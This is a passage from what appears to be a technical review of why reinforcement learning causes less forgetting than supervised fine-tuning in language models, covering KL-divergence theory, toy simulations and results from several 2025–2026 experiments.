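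The RL identity also holds only if β is greater than zero, because the formula for π* divides by it. Shenfeld and colleagues used no penalty and still found little forgetting. Chen and colleagues removed the penalty and found about the same balance of gain and drop, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. The penalty that the identity requires is therefore not the main reason RL forgets less.

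### Simulations with one peak and two

The usual intuition about the two directions of KL divergence suggests that RL should forget more. KL(π*‖π) becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to something the target does often, so minimising it spreads the model's probability over everything in the target. KL(π‖π*) becomes very large if the model often does something the target would almost never do, but it increases only slightly if the model neglects part of the target. Minimising it can therefore lead the model to concentrate on one part of the target and abandon the rest.

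Chen and colleagues tested this intuition by replacing the language model with bell curves on a line. An old peak at −3, with 75% of the probability, represented existing knowledge, and a new peak at 3.5, with 25%, represented the new task. They measured gain and drop by how much the model's curve overlapped each peak, on a scale from 0 to 1, and stopped training when the gain reached 0.9.

In the first simulation, the model was a single bell curve that began close to the old peak. SFT lost 0.64 of the overlap with that peak and RL lost 0.70, as the usual intuition predicts. A single curve cannot cover two distant peaks. SFT stretched it across the gap and so kept slightly more overlap with the old peak.

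In the second simulation, the model had two peaks. One held 75% of its probability and lay near the old peak, while the other held 25% and lay at 0.5, between the old peak and the new one. RL moved the second peak to the new task and left the first largely unchanged. SFT shifted probability away from the old peak to cover the new one and lost 0.12 of the overlap. Lowering the learning rate did not solve this, because the model then failed to learn the new peak.

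RL's advantage also shrank when the new task was further from the model's second peak. In the main simulation, they started 3 units apart. When Chen and colleagues increased this distance to between 4 and 6 units, RL began to cause forgetting too. A new task that is very unlike anything the model does may therefore cause forgetting under either method.

Chen and colleagues argue that the two-peaked model is more realistic because language models can already do many things. But the second peak in their model served no purpose before training, so moving it did not harm any existing ability. In a language model, the part that adapts to a new task may already be needed for another.

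The two methods may also have had different targets. SFT drew its training samples only from the new peak. The paper's main text describes both methods as fitting that peak, but its appendix gives the full mixture of old and new peaks as the target. If RL was fitting the mixture, its objective favored keeping the old peak, unlike SFT's.

### The target matters more than the direction

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) analyze the same model mathematically in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* and make the difference in targets explicit. They distinguish two kinds of forgetting. In mass forgetting, the model stops giving any probability to the old peak. In old-component drift, the old peak keeps its probability but moves from where it should be.

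The analysis isolates mass forgetting by giving the model the exact shapes of both peaks and letting it learn only w, the share of probability on the old one. SFT on new data minimises KL(p_new‖q_w), where q_w is the model's mixture of the two peaks. If the peaks do not overlap, this equals −log(1 − w), which is 1.39 when w is 0.75 and zero only when w is zero. SFT therefore removes the old peak entirely, even though the model already represents it perfectly. The minimum is also at w = 0 when the peaks overlap, provided the two distributions are distinct.

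The analysis models RL as minimising KL(q_w‖target), where the target keeps a chosen share of old behaviour. The minimum is at exactly that share, so the old behaviour keeps its intended probability mass and there is no "mass forgetting". The old peak also drifts little if it is already in the right place, because only its overlap with the new peak can move it. That effect shrinks roughly in proportion to exp(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance between the peaks in standard deviations. This factor is 0.14 at a distance of 4 and 0.0003 at a distance of 8.

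The theorem and the earlier simulations measure different distances. In the theorem, a large distance between the old and new behaviour protects the old peak. The simulations varied how far the model had to move to reach the new task, and a large distance made RL forget. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's guarantee of fast convergence applies only once the model is close to the solution, so it does not cover a model that is still far from it.

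The comparison is uneven, because SFT sees only new data while RL's target includes old behaviour. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* that the conclusion depends on both the objective and the target. Swapping the targets shows this. If a fifth of the SFT data comes from the old peak, SFT settles on w = 0.2 and keeps that peak. If the RL target contains only the new peak, the divergence is zero only when w is zero, so RL removes the old peak, as SFT did when it saw only new data.

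This helps to explain why adding pretraining text worked so well for InstructGPT, since it put old behaviour back into what the model was learning. In the mixture model, replaying old examples helps RL in a different way. RL's target already includes the old behaviour, but a batch sampled from the model may contain no examples of it by chance, and the update then reflects only the new task. With 5% replay in a batch of 64, the probability that the batch contains no old examples is at most 4%.

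On-policy self-distillation separates the source of the text from the target even more clearly. The student's fresh samples determine which partial responses it trains on, while the teacher copy determines what it learns to do next. If the copy has seen a solution that uses the quadratic formula, it will prefer answer B, and training will pull the student towards the third row of the four-answer table. Wang and colleagues prove that the extra distance, compared with the closest policy of equal accuracy, is the KL divergence from the teacher's distribution to that closest policy, which is 1.51 nats in the example. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan are more optimistic about self-distillation, which avoids mass forgetting in their mixture model if the demonstrator is strong enough.

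*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) provides some experimental evidence that the target matters. It compares distillation on the student's own fresh responses with distillation on off-policy ones, and separately varies the direction of the KL divergence. The best average accuracy was 72% with fresh responses and 73% with off-policy ones. At the same learning rate, the off-policy version forgot slightly less in nearly every comparison, so fresh sampling gave no clear protection against forgetting when a teacher supplied the signal. The learning rate had a larger effect than either the source of the responses or the direction of the KL divergence.

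### Why a change on new prompts should harm old tasks

In the bell-curve models, old and new behaviour share one probability distribution, so making the new more likely makes the old less likely. A language model has a separate distribution for each prompt, so making it more likely to answer a chemistry question correctly takes no probability away from its translation of a French sentence. The translation can get worse only because the same weights produce both outputs. Neither of the 2025 theories includes those shared weights, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they lack a mechanism linking change on the new task to harm on old ones.

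The link between forgetting and KL divergence is much simpler when the divergence is measured on the old prompts. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) gives an exact result for cross-entropy, the loss used in SFT. If the old model's predictions, p_A, match the true distribution of answers, and further training changes them to p_B, the loss rises by the average of log p_A(y) − log p_B(y) over the true answers. That average is KL(p_A‖p_B), so forgetting equals the KL divergence. The old model comes first in this divergence, as it does in the measure of drift.

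Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove a weaker result for reward instead of loss. For a reward between 0 and 1, the change in the average score on the old task is at most

√(KL(π_old‖π)/2)

with the divergence taken over whole responses to the old task's prompts. A divergence of 0.02 nats can change accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. At 2 nats the limit reaches 100 points and no longer rules anything out. A small change on old prompts therefore guarantees little forgetting, but a large one does not guarantee much.

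Drift is measured on the new task's prompts, and Luo and colleagues argue that it indicates how much the model changes on the old task's prompts only when the two sets of prompts are similar. For example, in a model with two weights, one might affect only the new task and the other only the old one. Changing the first would cause drift without forgetting, while changing the second would cause forgetting that doesn't show up as drift. Any general link between drift and forgetting must therefore come from weights that affect both tasks.

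Experiments also show that a smaller KL divergence does not always mean less forgetting. Luo and colleagues trained vision-language models on a series of reasoning tasks and found that the usual KL penalty, computed on the current task, made the models learn less without reducing forgetting. OpenAI got a similar result when it tried a much stronger penalty on InstructGPT. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), an RL model retained more of its earlier ability than an SFT model, even though the RL model's outputs had moved further in KL divergence.

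### How a teacher's style can cause errors

Liang and colleagues demonstrate a possible mechanism in a small classifier with shared weights. Each question has two possible answers, and the model can express each answer in several styles, just as "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" all express the same number. The same rule determines the correct answer in every task, but the tasks' prompts differ in other features. The SFT teacher always gives the correct answer and uses some styles more than others. The RL reward depends only on the answer.

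Suppose a prompt has two features, one that determines the correct answer and one that reflects the prompt's topic. The model has already learned to score "yes" and "yep" by the first feature, and "no" and "nope" by the negative of that feature. For a prompt with features (−0.2, 2), "yes" scores −0.2 and "no" scores 0.2, so the model correctly answers "no".

Now the model trains on a new task whose prompts usually have a high topic feature. The teacher always writes "yes" rather than "yep", which is just as correct, but uses "no" and "nope" equally often. SFT can fit this preference by raising the score for "yes" by, say, 0.3 per unit of the topic feature and lowering the score for "yep" by the same amount. On the earlier prompt, "yes" now scores −0.2 + 0.6 = 0.4, which beats "no" at 0.2, so the model gets that old question wrong.

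Liang and colleagues prove that this can happen even with unlimited data. They start from a model that makes no errors on the old task and has no preference between styles. If the new prompts have a non-zero average feature and the teacher's preference is stronger for one answer than the other, SFT causes errors on both tasks during an initial period of training. RL causes none, because it rewards all correct styles equally and so never creates a preference between them. The guaranteed minimum error is higher when the teacher's preference is stronger, the old model's margin for error is smaller, or the old prompts are more similar to the new ones.

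The harm is temporary in this model, because continued SFT with small enough steps eventually brings the errors on both tasks back to zero. But practical fine-tuning runs are short, often only one or two passes through the data, so they may end before the harm is undone.

RL's perfect record depends on starting with no preferences, which is unrealistic for a language model. Lochab and colleagues show that RL strengthens whatever preferences the model already has among correct answers, so the same kind of error could arise from the model's own style. When Liang and colleagues ran simulations with only 25 prompts per task, RL did cause forgetting, but less than SFT at every learning rate they compared.

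When the simulations were repeated with a teacher who used every correct style equally often, the difference between SFT and RL disappeared with large samples, but SFT still made more errors with small ones. The teacher's style therefore explains only part of the gap, even in this simple model.

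## Controlled comparisons of reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Shenfeld et al. and Chen et al. developed their theories to explain their own experiments, in which models trained with RL kept far more of their earlier abilities than models trained with SFT on outside text. Both groups also removed parts of RL to see which one preserved those abilities. Later reruns showed that much of the forgetting under SFT depends on the learning rate, which complicates their answer.

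### Each method at its best

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open chat model, on one new task at a time: mathematics problems, multiple-choice chemistry questions, or choosing a software tool and filling in its inputs. They also trained OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter model that controls a robot arm, to pick up a can in simulation. SFT and RL used the same prompts. On the language tasks, RL used GRPO with 64 attempts per prompt, a reward of 1 or 0, and no KL penalty.

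The SFT data came from other models. For mathematics, the researchers sampled up to 16 solutions per problem from DeepSeek R1, a far larger reasoning model, and kept one that reached the right answer. They found such a solution for 96% of the problems. GPT-4o wrote the chemistry answers, and the robot model imitated successful runs by an earlier robot model, RT-1.

To measure forgetting, the researchers gave the language models six standard tests of knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction following and programming, and had the robot open and close drawers. For each method, they tried many combinations of learning rate, training length and batch size (the number of examples used in each update), then compared the best trade-offs between learning the new task and forgetting.

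As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on the old tests barely moved with RL but fell with SFT. When SFT was used on mathematics, even a small gain in accuracy came with a sharp drop in the old scores. In chemistry and tool use, the SFT model kept more of its old ability at modest accuracy but lost it quickly as accuracy rose further. Mathematics may be an extreme case, since R1's long chains of reasoning look very different from what a 3B chat model writes.

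A model's test score can drop because its answer format changed, so the researchers also compared how the models represent random Wikipedia paragraphs internally. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the starting model, a model trained with RL scored 0.94, and an SFT model with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56. SFT had therefore changed more than the answer format, although a changed representation does not prove that the model lost an ability.

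### Gains and drops on three tasks

Chen and colleagues used Llama chat models with one and eight billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 chat models with 1.5 and seven billion. They trained each model to follow checkable instructions (IFEval), answer general knowledge questions (MMLU), or play Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by combining given numbers with basic arithmetic. They then tested each model on the two tasks it had not trained on, on mathematics problems, and on WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, two safety sets that measure resistance to jailbreaks and refusal of harmful requests.

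For ordinary SFT, the researchers kept only the correct answers from Llama 3.3 70B. GRPO sampled five answers per prompt. The table gives the results in percentage points for the two larger models. REINFORCE is a simpler RL algorithm.

| Model and trained task | SFT gain | SFT drop | REINFORCE gain | REINFORCE drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
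| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 8.6 | −0.1 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 7.5 | −0.8 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 6.4 | −0.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 11.9 | −0.1 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The MMLU rows give the fairest comparison. Qwen gained about as much from SFT as from GRPO, but it lost 14.6 points elsewhere after SFT and 0.2 after GRPO. Llama gained more from GRPO than from SFT and lost nothing elsewhere after GRPO. On IFEval, SFT raised both models' scores by about seven points more than GRPO did, which may explain some of SFT's larger drop elsewhere.

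The Countdown rows are weaker evidence than they look. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) left Countdown out of their reruns in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* because the SFT answers that Chen's group released contain no reasoning. The RL models could work through a puzzle before answering, while the SFT models learned from answers that skipped this step. That may be why GRPO gained so much more than SFT on Llama. Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended chat, fell from 41.6% to zero after SFT on Countdown but was 42.0% after RL. The missing reasoning may also explain this difference, since a model that has learned to reply with a bare equation will lose almost every comparison. After SFT on MMLU the win rate fell less, to 11.6%, and RL again left it almost unchanged.

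### Removing one ingredient at a time

Since RL forgot little even without a KL penalty, something else must protect the model. One candidate is learning from wrong answers, which RL makes less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the chemistry questions with four training objectives:

| Source of the answers | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, sampled afresh | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
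| Other models, fixed in advance | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce amounts to SFT on whatever the current model gets right. SimPO is a preference method that takes a correct answer y₊ and a wrong answer y₋ and minimises

−log σ(log π(y₊|x) − log π(y₋|x) − 1)

which pushes the model to favour the correct answer by a clear margin. The correct answers were the same ones that SFT used, and an outside model supplied the wrong ones.

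1–0 Reinforce had a similar trade-off between learning and forgetting to GRPO, and SimPO resembled SFT. Sampling answers from the current model therefore reduced forgetting considerably, while learning from wrong answers did little to reduce it. However, the two rows of the table differ both in who wrote the answers and in when they were written. No cell covers training on answers that the model wrote once, before training, so the experiment cannot show whether the benefit came from using the model's own answers or from sampling new ones as the model changed.

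### The rival explanation

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, credit the advantage estimate instead. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on seven visual question-answering tasks in sequence. Accuracy on the seven tasks ended an average of 10.4 points below each task's best level after SFT, and 2.3 points below after GRPO. On MMMU, a general test not used in training, SFT lowered the score from 52.1% to 40.1% and GRPO raised it to 54.2%.

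However, SFT also learned more, scoring 62.2% on questions about pathology images against 41.3% for GRPO, and its learning rate was ten times as high. Part of the difference in forgetting may come from how much each method changed the model.

GRPO computes the advantage of a response with reward r as

A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If every response to a prompt earns the same reward, GRPO gives them all zero weight, so it makes no reward-driven update on a question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. SFT pushes the model towards the reference answer in both cases. Lai and colleagues argue that this selectivity protects earlier knowledge, and they ruled out two other explanations. Average accuracy across the seven tasks was 60.0%, and it barely changed when they removed the KL penalty (59.5%) or trained without written reasoning (59.4%). Without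 the penalty, however, training became unstable enough to need several restarts, and the score on POPE, a test for imagined objects, fell from 86.6% to 74.2% when the model reasoned before answering.

REINFORCE tests the advantage explanation because it weights each response by its raw reward, so a correct answer gets full weight even on a question the model has mastered. Chen and colleagues found that REINFORCE forgot about as little as GRPO on MMLU and Countdown, but it also learned much less on several tasks, which makes low forgetting easier to achieve. On IFEval, it forgot more than GRPO without learning more, so the advantage estimate may reduce forgetting somewhat there. The 1–0 Reinforce result is stronger evidence against Lai's account because Shenfeld's group compared whole trade-off curves instead of single runs.

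One of Lai and colleagues' own experiments also fits poorly with their explanation. Before training on each task, they discarded the prompts on which the model never succeeded. If GRPO already ignores such prompts, discarding them should make little difference to forgetting, but forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. On the other hand, ReMax, an RL algorithm with a different advantage estimate, lost 12.1 points on MMLU-Pro when the model reasoned before answering, while GRPO gained 0.8. Both algorithms trained on fresh samples, so the choice of advantage estimate can have a large effect.

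A short calculation brings the two accounts closer together. Suppose a model answers a question correctly every time. REINFORCE then gives every sampled answer a weight of 1, and the average update is

Σ π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) = Σ ∇π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights. The probabilities always add up to one, so raising the probability of every answer in proportion to how often it appears leaves the model where it was. The updates cancel on average even without an advantage estimate, which only removes the random noise around zero. But they cancel only if the answers come from the current model. A fixed answer from another model pulls in the same direction every time it appears. Much of the selectivity that Lai's group attributes to the advantage therefore comes from fresh sampling.

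### The model's own answers, fixed or fresh

Chen and colleagues test most directly whether it matters who wrote the training answers, using a method they call Self-SFT. The starting model wrote five answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained it on all the correct ones for two epochs. The table shows how much performance on other tasks dropped for the two smaller models.

| Model and trained task | SFT on Llama 70B's answers | Self-SFT | GRPO |
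|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

The average drop is about 21 points with the larger model's answers, 17 with the model's own fixed answers and half a point with GRPO. Changing only who wrote the fixed answers gave a small and unreliable benefit. Training on their own answers clearly helped the models on instruction following, though they also learned more there from SFT on the larger model's answers. On MMLU, both models forgot slightly more when they trained on their own answers.

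Iterative-SFT keeps the correctness filter and the SFT loss, with no KL penalty and no negative examples, but the current model writes new answers at the start of each epoch. Chen and colleagues tested it on the two Qwen models with IFEval and MMLU, training until accuracy on the trained task matched that of ordinary SFT. The models forgot no more, or only slightly more, than they did with GRPO. Some of these runs lasted more epochs than Self-SFT, so longer training cannot explain why Self-SFT caused more forgetting.

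This suggests that a model's own outputs protect it mainly while they are recent. Once training has changed the model, imitating its earlier answers is much like imitating another model's text. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar contrast, in which SFT on successful answers from a copy of the model that was given extra information caused more forgetting than on-policy training with the same kind of teacher.

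Iterative-SFT may also succeed because it avoids repetition. Self-SFT trains on the same few answers twice, which reinforces any wordings that are over-represented by chance. With fresh samples, the over-represented wordings differ from one sample to the next, so their effects partly cancel. Researchers could separate the effects of staleness and repetition by drawing new answers in every epoch from a frozen copy of the starting model, but Chen and colleagues do not report such a run.

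SFT on answers saved from a model's GRPO run gained slightly less than GRPO itself and caused slightly more forgetting. These answers were not on-policy for the model being fine-tuned, because they came from different stages of another training run. Sampling fresh answers from the current model is therefore not essential, and text from a range of models close to the one in training may be enough. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also attributes the success of replaying model-written answers from old tasks to how close the text is to the model's own distribution, and not to its quality alone.

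### How much depends on the learning rate

Joshi and colleagues reran four of Chen's comparisons on Llama models and found settings at which SFT causes much less forgetting. They used the same answers from Llama 3.3 70B, but cut the learning rate to a fifth or a tenth and the batch size from 128 to 16 or 32. Each cell gives the gain, then the drop, averaged over three runs.

| Model and trained task | SFT, high learning rate | SFT, low learning rate | GRPO |
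|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 9.3 / 33.0 | 12.1 / −0.6 | 12.0 / 1.2 |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 22.6 / 25.9 | 18.2 / 1.6 | 21.4 / 2.0 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 4.3 / 24.0 | 6.2 / 2.7 | 8.7 / 0.1 |
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 26.3 / 20.8 | 24.6 / 3.9 | 21.6 / 0.3 |

Both SFT columns use text of the same age from the same author, but most of the forgetting disappeared with the gentler settings. The models also learned more on MMLU with these settings. On that task, SFT on another model's answers worked as well as GRPO for the 8B model. GRPO still worked better for the 1B model, which forgot almost nothing when trained with GRPO. The comparison slightly favours SFT, because the researchers looked for SFT settings that reduced forgetting but did not tune GRPO in the same way.

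In Chen's experiments, Self-SFT at a lower learning rate had taught the model too little. The batch size may explain the different result. With 16 examples per update instead of 128, a model takes eight times as many steps per epoch, so it can learn the task through many small changes. Joshi and colleagues found that, at low learning rates, smaller batches generally matched or improved the gain without increasing forgetting.

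The learning rate behind Chen's original results for the larger models is uncertain. The paper's appendix gives 0.000005 for the 7B and 8B models, but the released training script gives a rate ten times higher for SFT. The reruns followed the script.

These results weaken the case for freshness but don't refute it. Chen's group trained the small models at a learning rate of 0.0001, which in the reruns made the 1B Llama forget heavily when it trained on outside text. At a lower rate, Self-SFT might also have caused little forgetting, and fresh answers would then have had less to prevent. Joshi and colleagues did not rerun Self-SFT or Iterative-SFT, so this remains open. If both methods used the same high rate, as the single rate given for each small model suggests, fresh answers at least made the model less sensitive to a poor choice of settings. That would be useful because developers cannot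 test every ability they might damage.

The learning rate does not account for all the disagreement. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their chemistry experiment with SFT on Qwen 2.5 models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and found that high accuracy came with substantial forgetting at every size. Joshi and colleagues trained the 7B and 14B models on the same chemistry questions. The 7B model gained 34.6 points on chemistry and lost an average of 1.4 across nine other abilities, while the 14B model gained 26.5 and lost 1.3. Their settings were within the range Shenfeld's group had searched. The demonstrations or the tests may have differed in some way that matters. Joshi's group also had trouble reproducing the amount of SFT forgetting reported in a later paper led by Shenfeld, and could not identify the cause.

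Heavy forgetting is still common with SFT. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that fine-tuned models scored an average of 33.2 percentage points lower on general capabilities than the models they came from. In one case, mathematics accuracy rose from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model stopped following formatting instructions.

### Larger models and unfamiliar tasks

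The main RL comparisons of 2025 used models of at most eight billion parameters. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, on mathematics. For RL they used GRPO on 48,000 problems, and for SFT they used 40,000 correct solutions by Qwen3-32B. SFT caused forgetting across more areas, but RL also lowered scores on some tasks. After RL on identical problems, one model's scores often rose where the other's fell, so the outcome depended on the starting model as well as the method. The learning rate for SFT was 50 times that for RL, so this comparison is open to the same objection as Chen's.

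The SFT results suggest that the source of the training solutions may matter. Gemma got worse on every task outside mathematics, while Qwen improved on some tests of knowledge and planning and beat the RL models on GPQA Diamond. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the solutions suited Qwen3-14B better because a larger model from the same family had written them. This fits the idea that how closely the text resembles the model's own outputs matters more than exactly which model wrote it. But Qwen was a base model, while Gemma had already been instruction-tuned, so Gemma may have had more capability to lose.

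They also found that after RL, a model often solved more problems on its first try but fewer within 1,024 tries than before, especially in mathematics. On a sample of 240 questions, the average number of distinct solution strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On BoxNet, however, a puzzle that the starting model rarely solved, RL raised the share solved within 1,024 tries from 34% to 51%.

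Averages can also hide losses. *CFA* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used RL to train Qwen3-VL models of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters on single visual domains. The average score across other tests stayed flat, which would count as almost no forgetting by the measure Chen's group used. But scores on CountBenchQA, a test of counting objects in pictures, fell by up to 67% of their original value, while scores on science and reasoning rose. Models from two other families lost 43% to 48% on their worst test. Four text-only models forgot little, so the earlier findings may hold better for text than for images. The training domains came from a benchmark that Luo and colleagues built from recent tasks unlikely to be in the models' pretraining data. In Chen's simulations, RL also began to cause forgetting when the new task was very different from anything the model already did.

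Long training can also reduce RL's advantage. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes models that lose abilities during RL on a fixed dataset. As a model improves, more prompts produce identical rewards and stop contributing to the updates, so the effective training data shift towards the prompts it still gets partly wrong. Lai's group credits this selectivity with preventing forgetting. It avoids needless updates on questions the model has mastered, but it also means that the reward does nothing to preserve those answers while the model learns from other prompts. An on-policy method can therefore overwrite skills that the model learned earlier in the same run.

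*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) studied robot models that learned tasks one after another and found that replacing RL with SFT brought back severe forgetting. Removing any of the method's other main components did too, so training on the models' own fresh attempts was not enough by itself to prevent it.

### The distance from alignment training

Nearly all these experiments trained a capability with checkable answers. A program can verify an equation or a multiple-choice answer, so the RL reward contained few errors for the model to exploit. Alignment training often uses a learned model to score helpfulness or harm, and models in the early RLHF pipelines lost capability under such scoring even though they trained on fresh samples of their own outputs. Chen's group included two safety sets, but only to test for forgetting. They therefore measured whether learning a skill such as arithmetic makes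 a model less safe, whereas the alignment tax concerns whether alignment training makes a model less capable.

Of the three tasks, instruction following is the closest to alignment, and it is where RL did the least to preserve Llama 8B's other capabilities. Training on it lowered the model's other scores by 3.4 points with GRPO and 7.7 with REINFORCE, while training on either of the other two tasks caused no loss. Instruction following was also the only task on which removing the KL penalty made a clear difference.

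## How well distance from the starting model predicts forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues claim that models trained with RL forget less than models trained with SFT, and that the training method affects forgetting only through drift, which is how far a model has moved from the starting model on the new task's prompts. Two models that have drifted equally far will have forgotten about the same amount, regardless of training method. If this is right, developers could estimate forgetting from drift without testing every old ability, and training on a model's own text would reduce forgetting only to the extent that it reduces drift.

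### A task small enough to train fully

Checking the claim takes hundreds of training runs, which would be very expensive with language models. RL on a language model also rarely continues until the model stops improving. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore built a toy task, ParityMNIST, from a standard dataset of handwritten digits. The network is given an image of a digit and can answer with any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for an image of a 4. As in many language tasks, very different policies can be equally accurate. The KL divergence can also be summed directly over the ten possible answers, without sampling.

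The researchers first trained a small three-layer network on 500 images of digits from ParityMNIST and 500 images from FashionMNIST, which shows ten types of clothing. Each even digit was labelled with a random even digit, and each odd digit with a random odd one. They then trained the network on ParityMNIST alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothes. RL rewarded any answer of the right parity, while SFT used one of two labellings. The first labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. The second picked either 0 or 4 at random for even digits, and either 1 or 5 for odd ones. The researchers used 15 learning rates and different schedules, and saved checkpoints during training, which gave them about 500 models per method.

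As in the four-answer example, the choice of labels can greatly affect how far training moves the network from its starting point. Suppose the starting network gives each correct answer 18% and each wrong one 2%. At 98% accuracy, KL(π0‖π) is 0.08 if the correct answers stay equally likely, but 1.94 if the network answers "0" 94% of the time and gives each of the other correct answers 1%.

### The best predictors in the toy task

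For each measure of change, the researchers fitted a quadratic curve to forgetting and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(π0‖π) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(π‖π0) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the sum of the absolute changes in probability) | 0.80 |
| Straight-line (L2) distance between the output probabilities | 0.56 |
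| Change in the weights, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in the internal activations, two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |

The two SFT labellings gave different trade-offs between accuracy and forgetting, but both fell on the same curve of forgetting against KL. Swapping the order of the two distributions in the KL made little difference. Total variation may predict forgetting less well because it barely changes when an answer's probability falls from 1% to 0.01%, while KL(π0‖π) keeps rising.

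Other researchers had suggested that RL causes less forgetting because it changes few weights. Shenfeld and colleagues traced these sparse updates to bfloat16, a low-precision number format in which very small changes are lost to rounding. When they repeated the training in a more precise format, the models performed identically but the updates were no longer sparse.

The toy experiment may overstate the link between distance and forgetting, because its two tasks share the same ten outputs. Output 0 stands for a digit in one task and a type of clothing in the other, so a network that learns to answer "0" to half the digits may also start to favour that type of clothing. Language models also reuse their vocabulary across tasks, but their prompts usually give much more information about which words fit the task.

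### Changing the labels

Drift could predict forgetting well without causing it, so Shenfeld and colleagues also ran SFT on labels chosen to keep KL as low as possible. The labels came from the filtered distribution in their theory, which keeps the starting model's proportions among the correct answers. SFT on these "oracle" labels forgot less than RL and gave the best trade-off in the experiment.

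The oracle labels are in effect fixed, self-generated data, and training on that kind of data caused heavy forgetting in Chen and colleagues' language models. Sample size may explain the difference, because labels for many similar digits can represent a distribution over ten answers far better than a few responses can represent the range of what a language model might write.

In another test on the toy task, a network trained with SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched it on both tasks, within the noise. This suggests that forgetting depends more on the distribution a model learns than on the algorithm used to learn it. Chen and colleagues found a similar result in language models trained with SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run. They give no KL values for those models, so the result fits the drift explanation but doesn't test it directly.

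Shenfeld and colleagues also compared the direction of the update at each training step with the direction that would most increase the network's error on clothing. Updates that caused a larger change in KL on the digits tended to point more in that direction.

### Weaker results in language models

When Shenfeld and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to the results from their language models, R² fell to 0.71. They attribute the remaining scatter to noise in the estimates of KL and accuracy.

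Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 between KL(π0‖π) and the drop on other tasks across their models, methods and tasks. That corresponds to an R² of only 0.27 for a straight line, so the gap between the two studies is wider than the figures 0.71 and 0.52 suggest. Each cell below gives the KL, then the drop in percentage points.

| Model and trained task | SFT on the model's own fixed answers | SFT on Llama 70B's answers | GRPO |
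|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

GRPO has the lowest KL and the smallest drop in every row, as the drift explanation predicts. But in four of the six rows, the SFT run with the higher KL had the smaller drop. For example, training Llama on its own MMLU answers produced a lower KL than training it on the larger model's answers (39.3 against 48.4) but a larger drop in capability (34.6 points against 28.9).

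KL predicts forgetting even less well across rows. Llama, trained on Countdown with GRPO, reached a KL of 70.6 and lost nothing, while Qwen, trained on MMLU with a fixed set of its own answers, reached only 3.0 and lost 14 points. Comparing runs only within a row and using the logarithm of KL raises the correlation to about 0.8, but it falls to about zero without GRPO. In these data, KL separates RL from SFT but barely predicts which of two SFT datasets will cause more forgetting.

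### Possible reasons for the disagreement

Chen and colleagues don't explain the reversals, so the following causes are conjecture.

They estimated each KL from 100 examples and do not report how much it varied between examples. If the standard deviation was about as large as the average, the gap between 39.3 and 48.4 is one and a half standard errors and could easily be chance. Noise is a less convincing explanation for Qwen on MMLU, where one KL is three times the other, although the drops differ by only two points.

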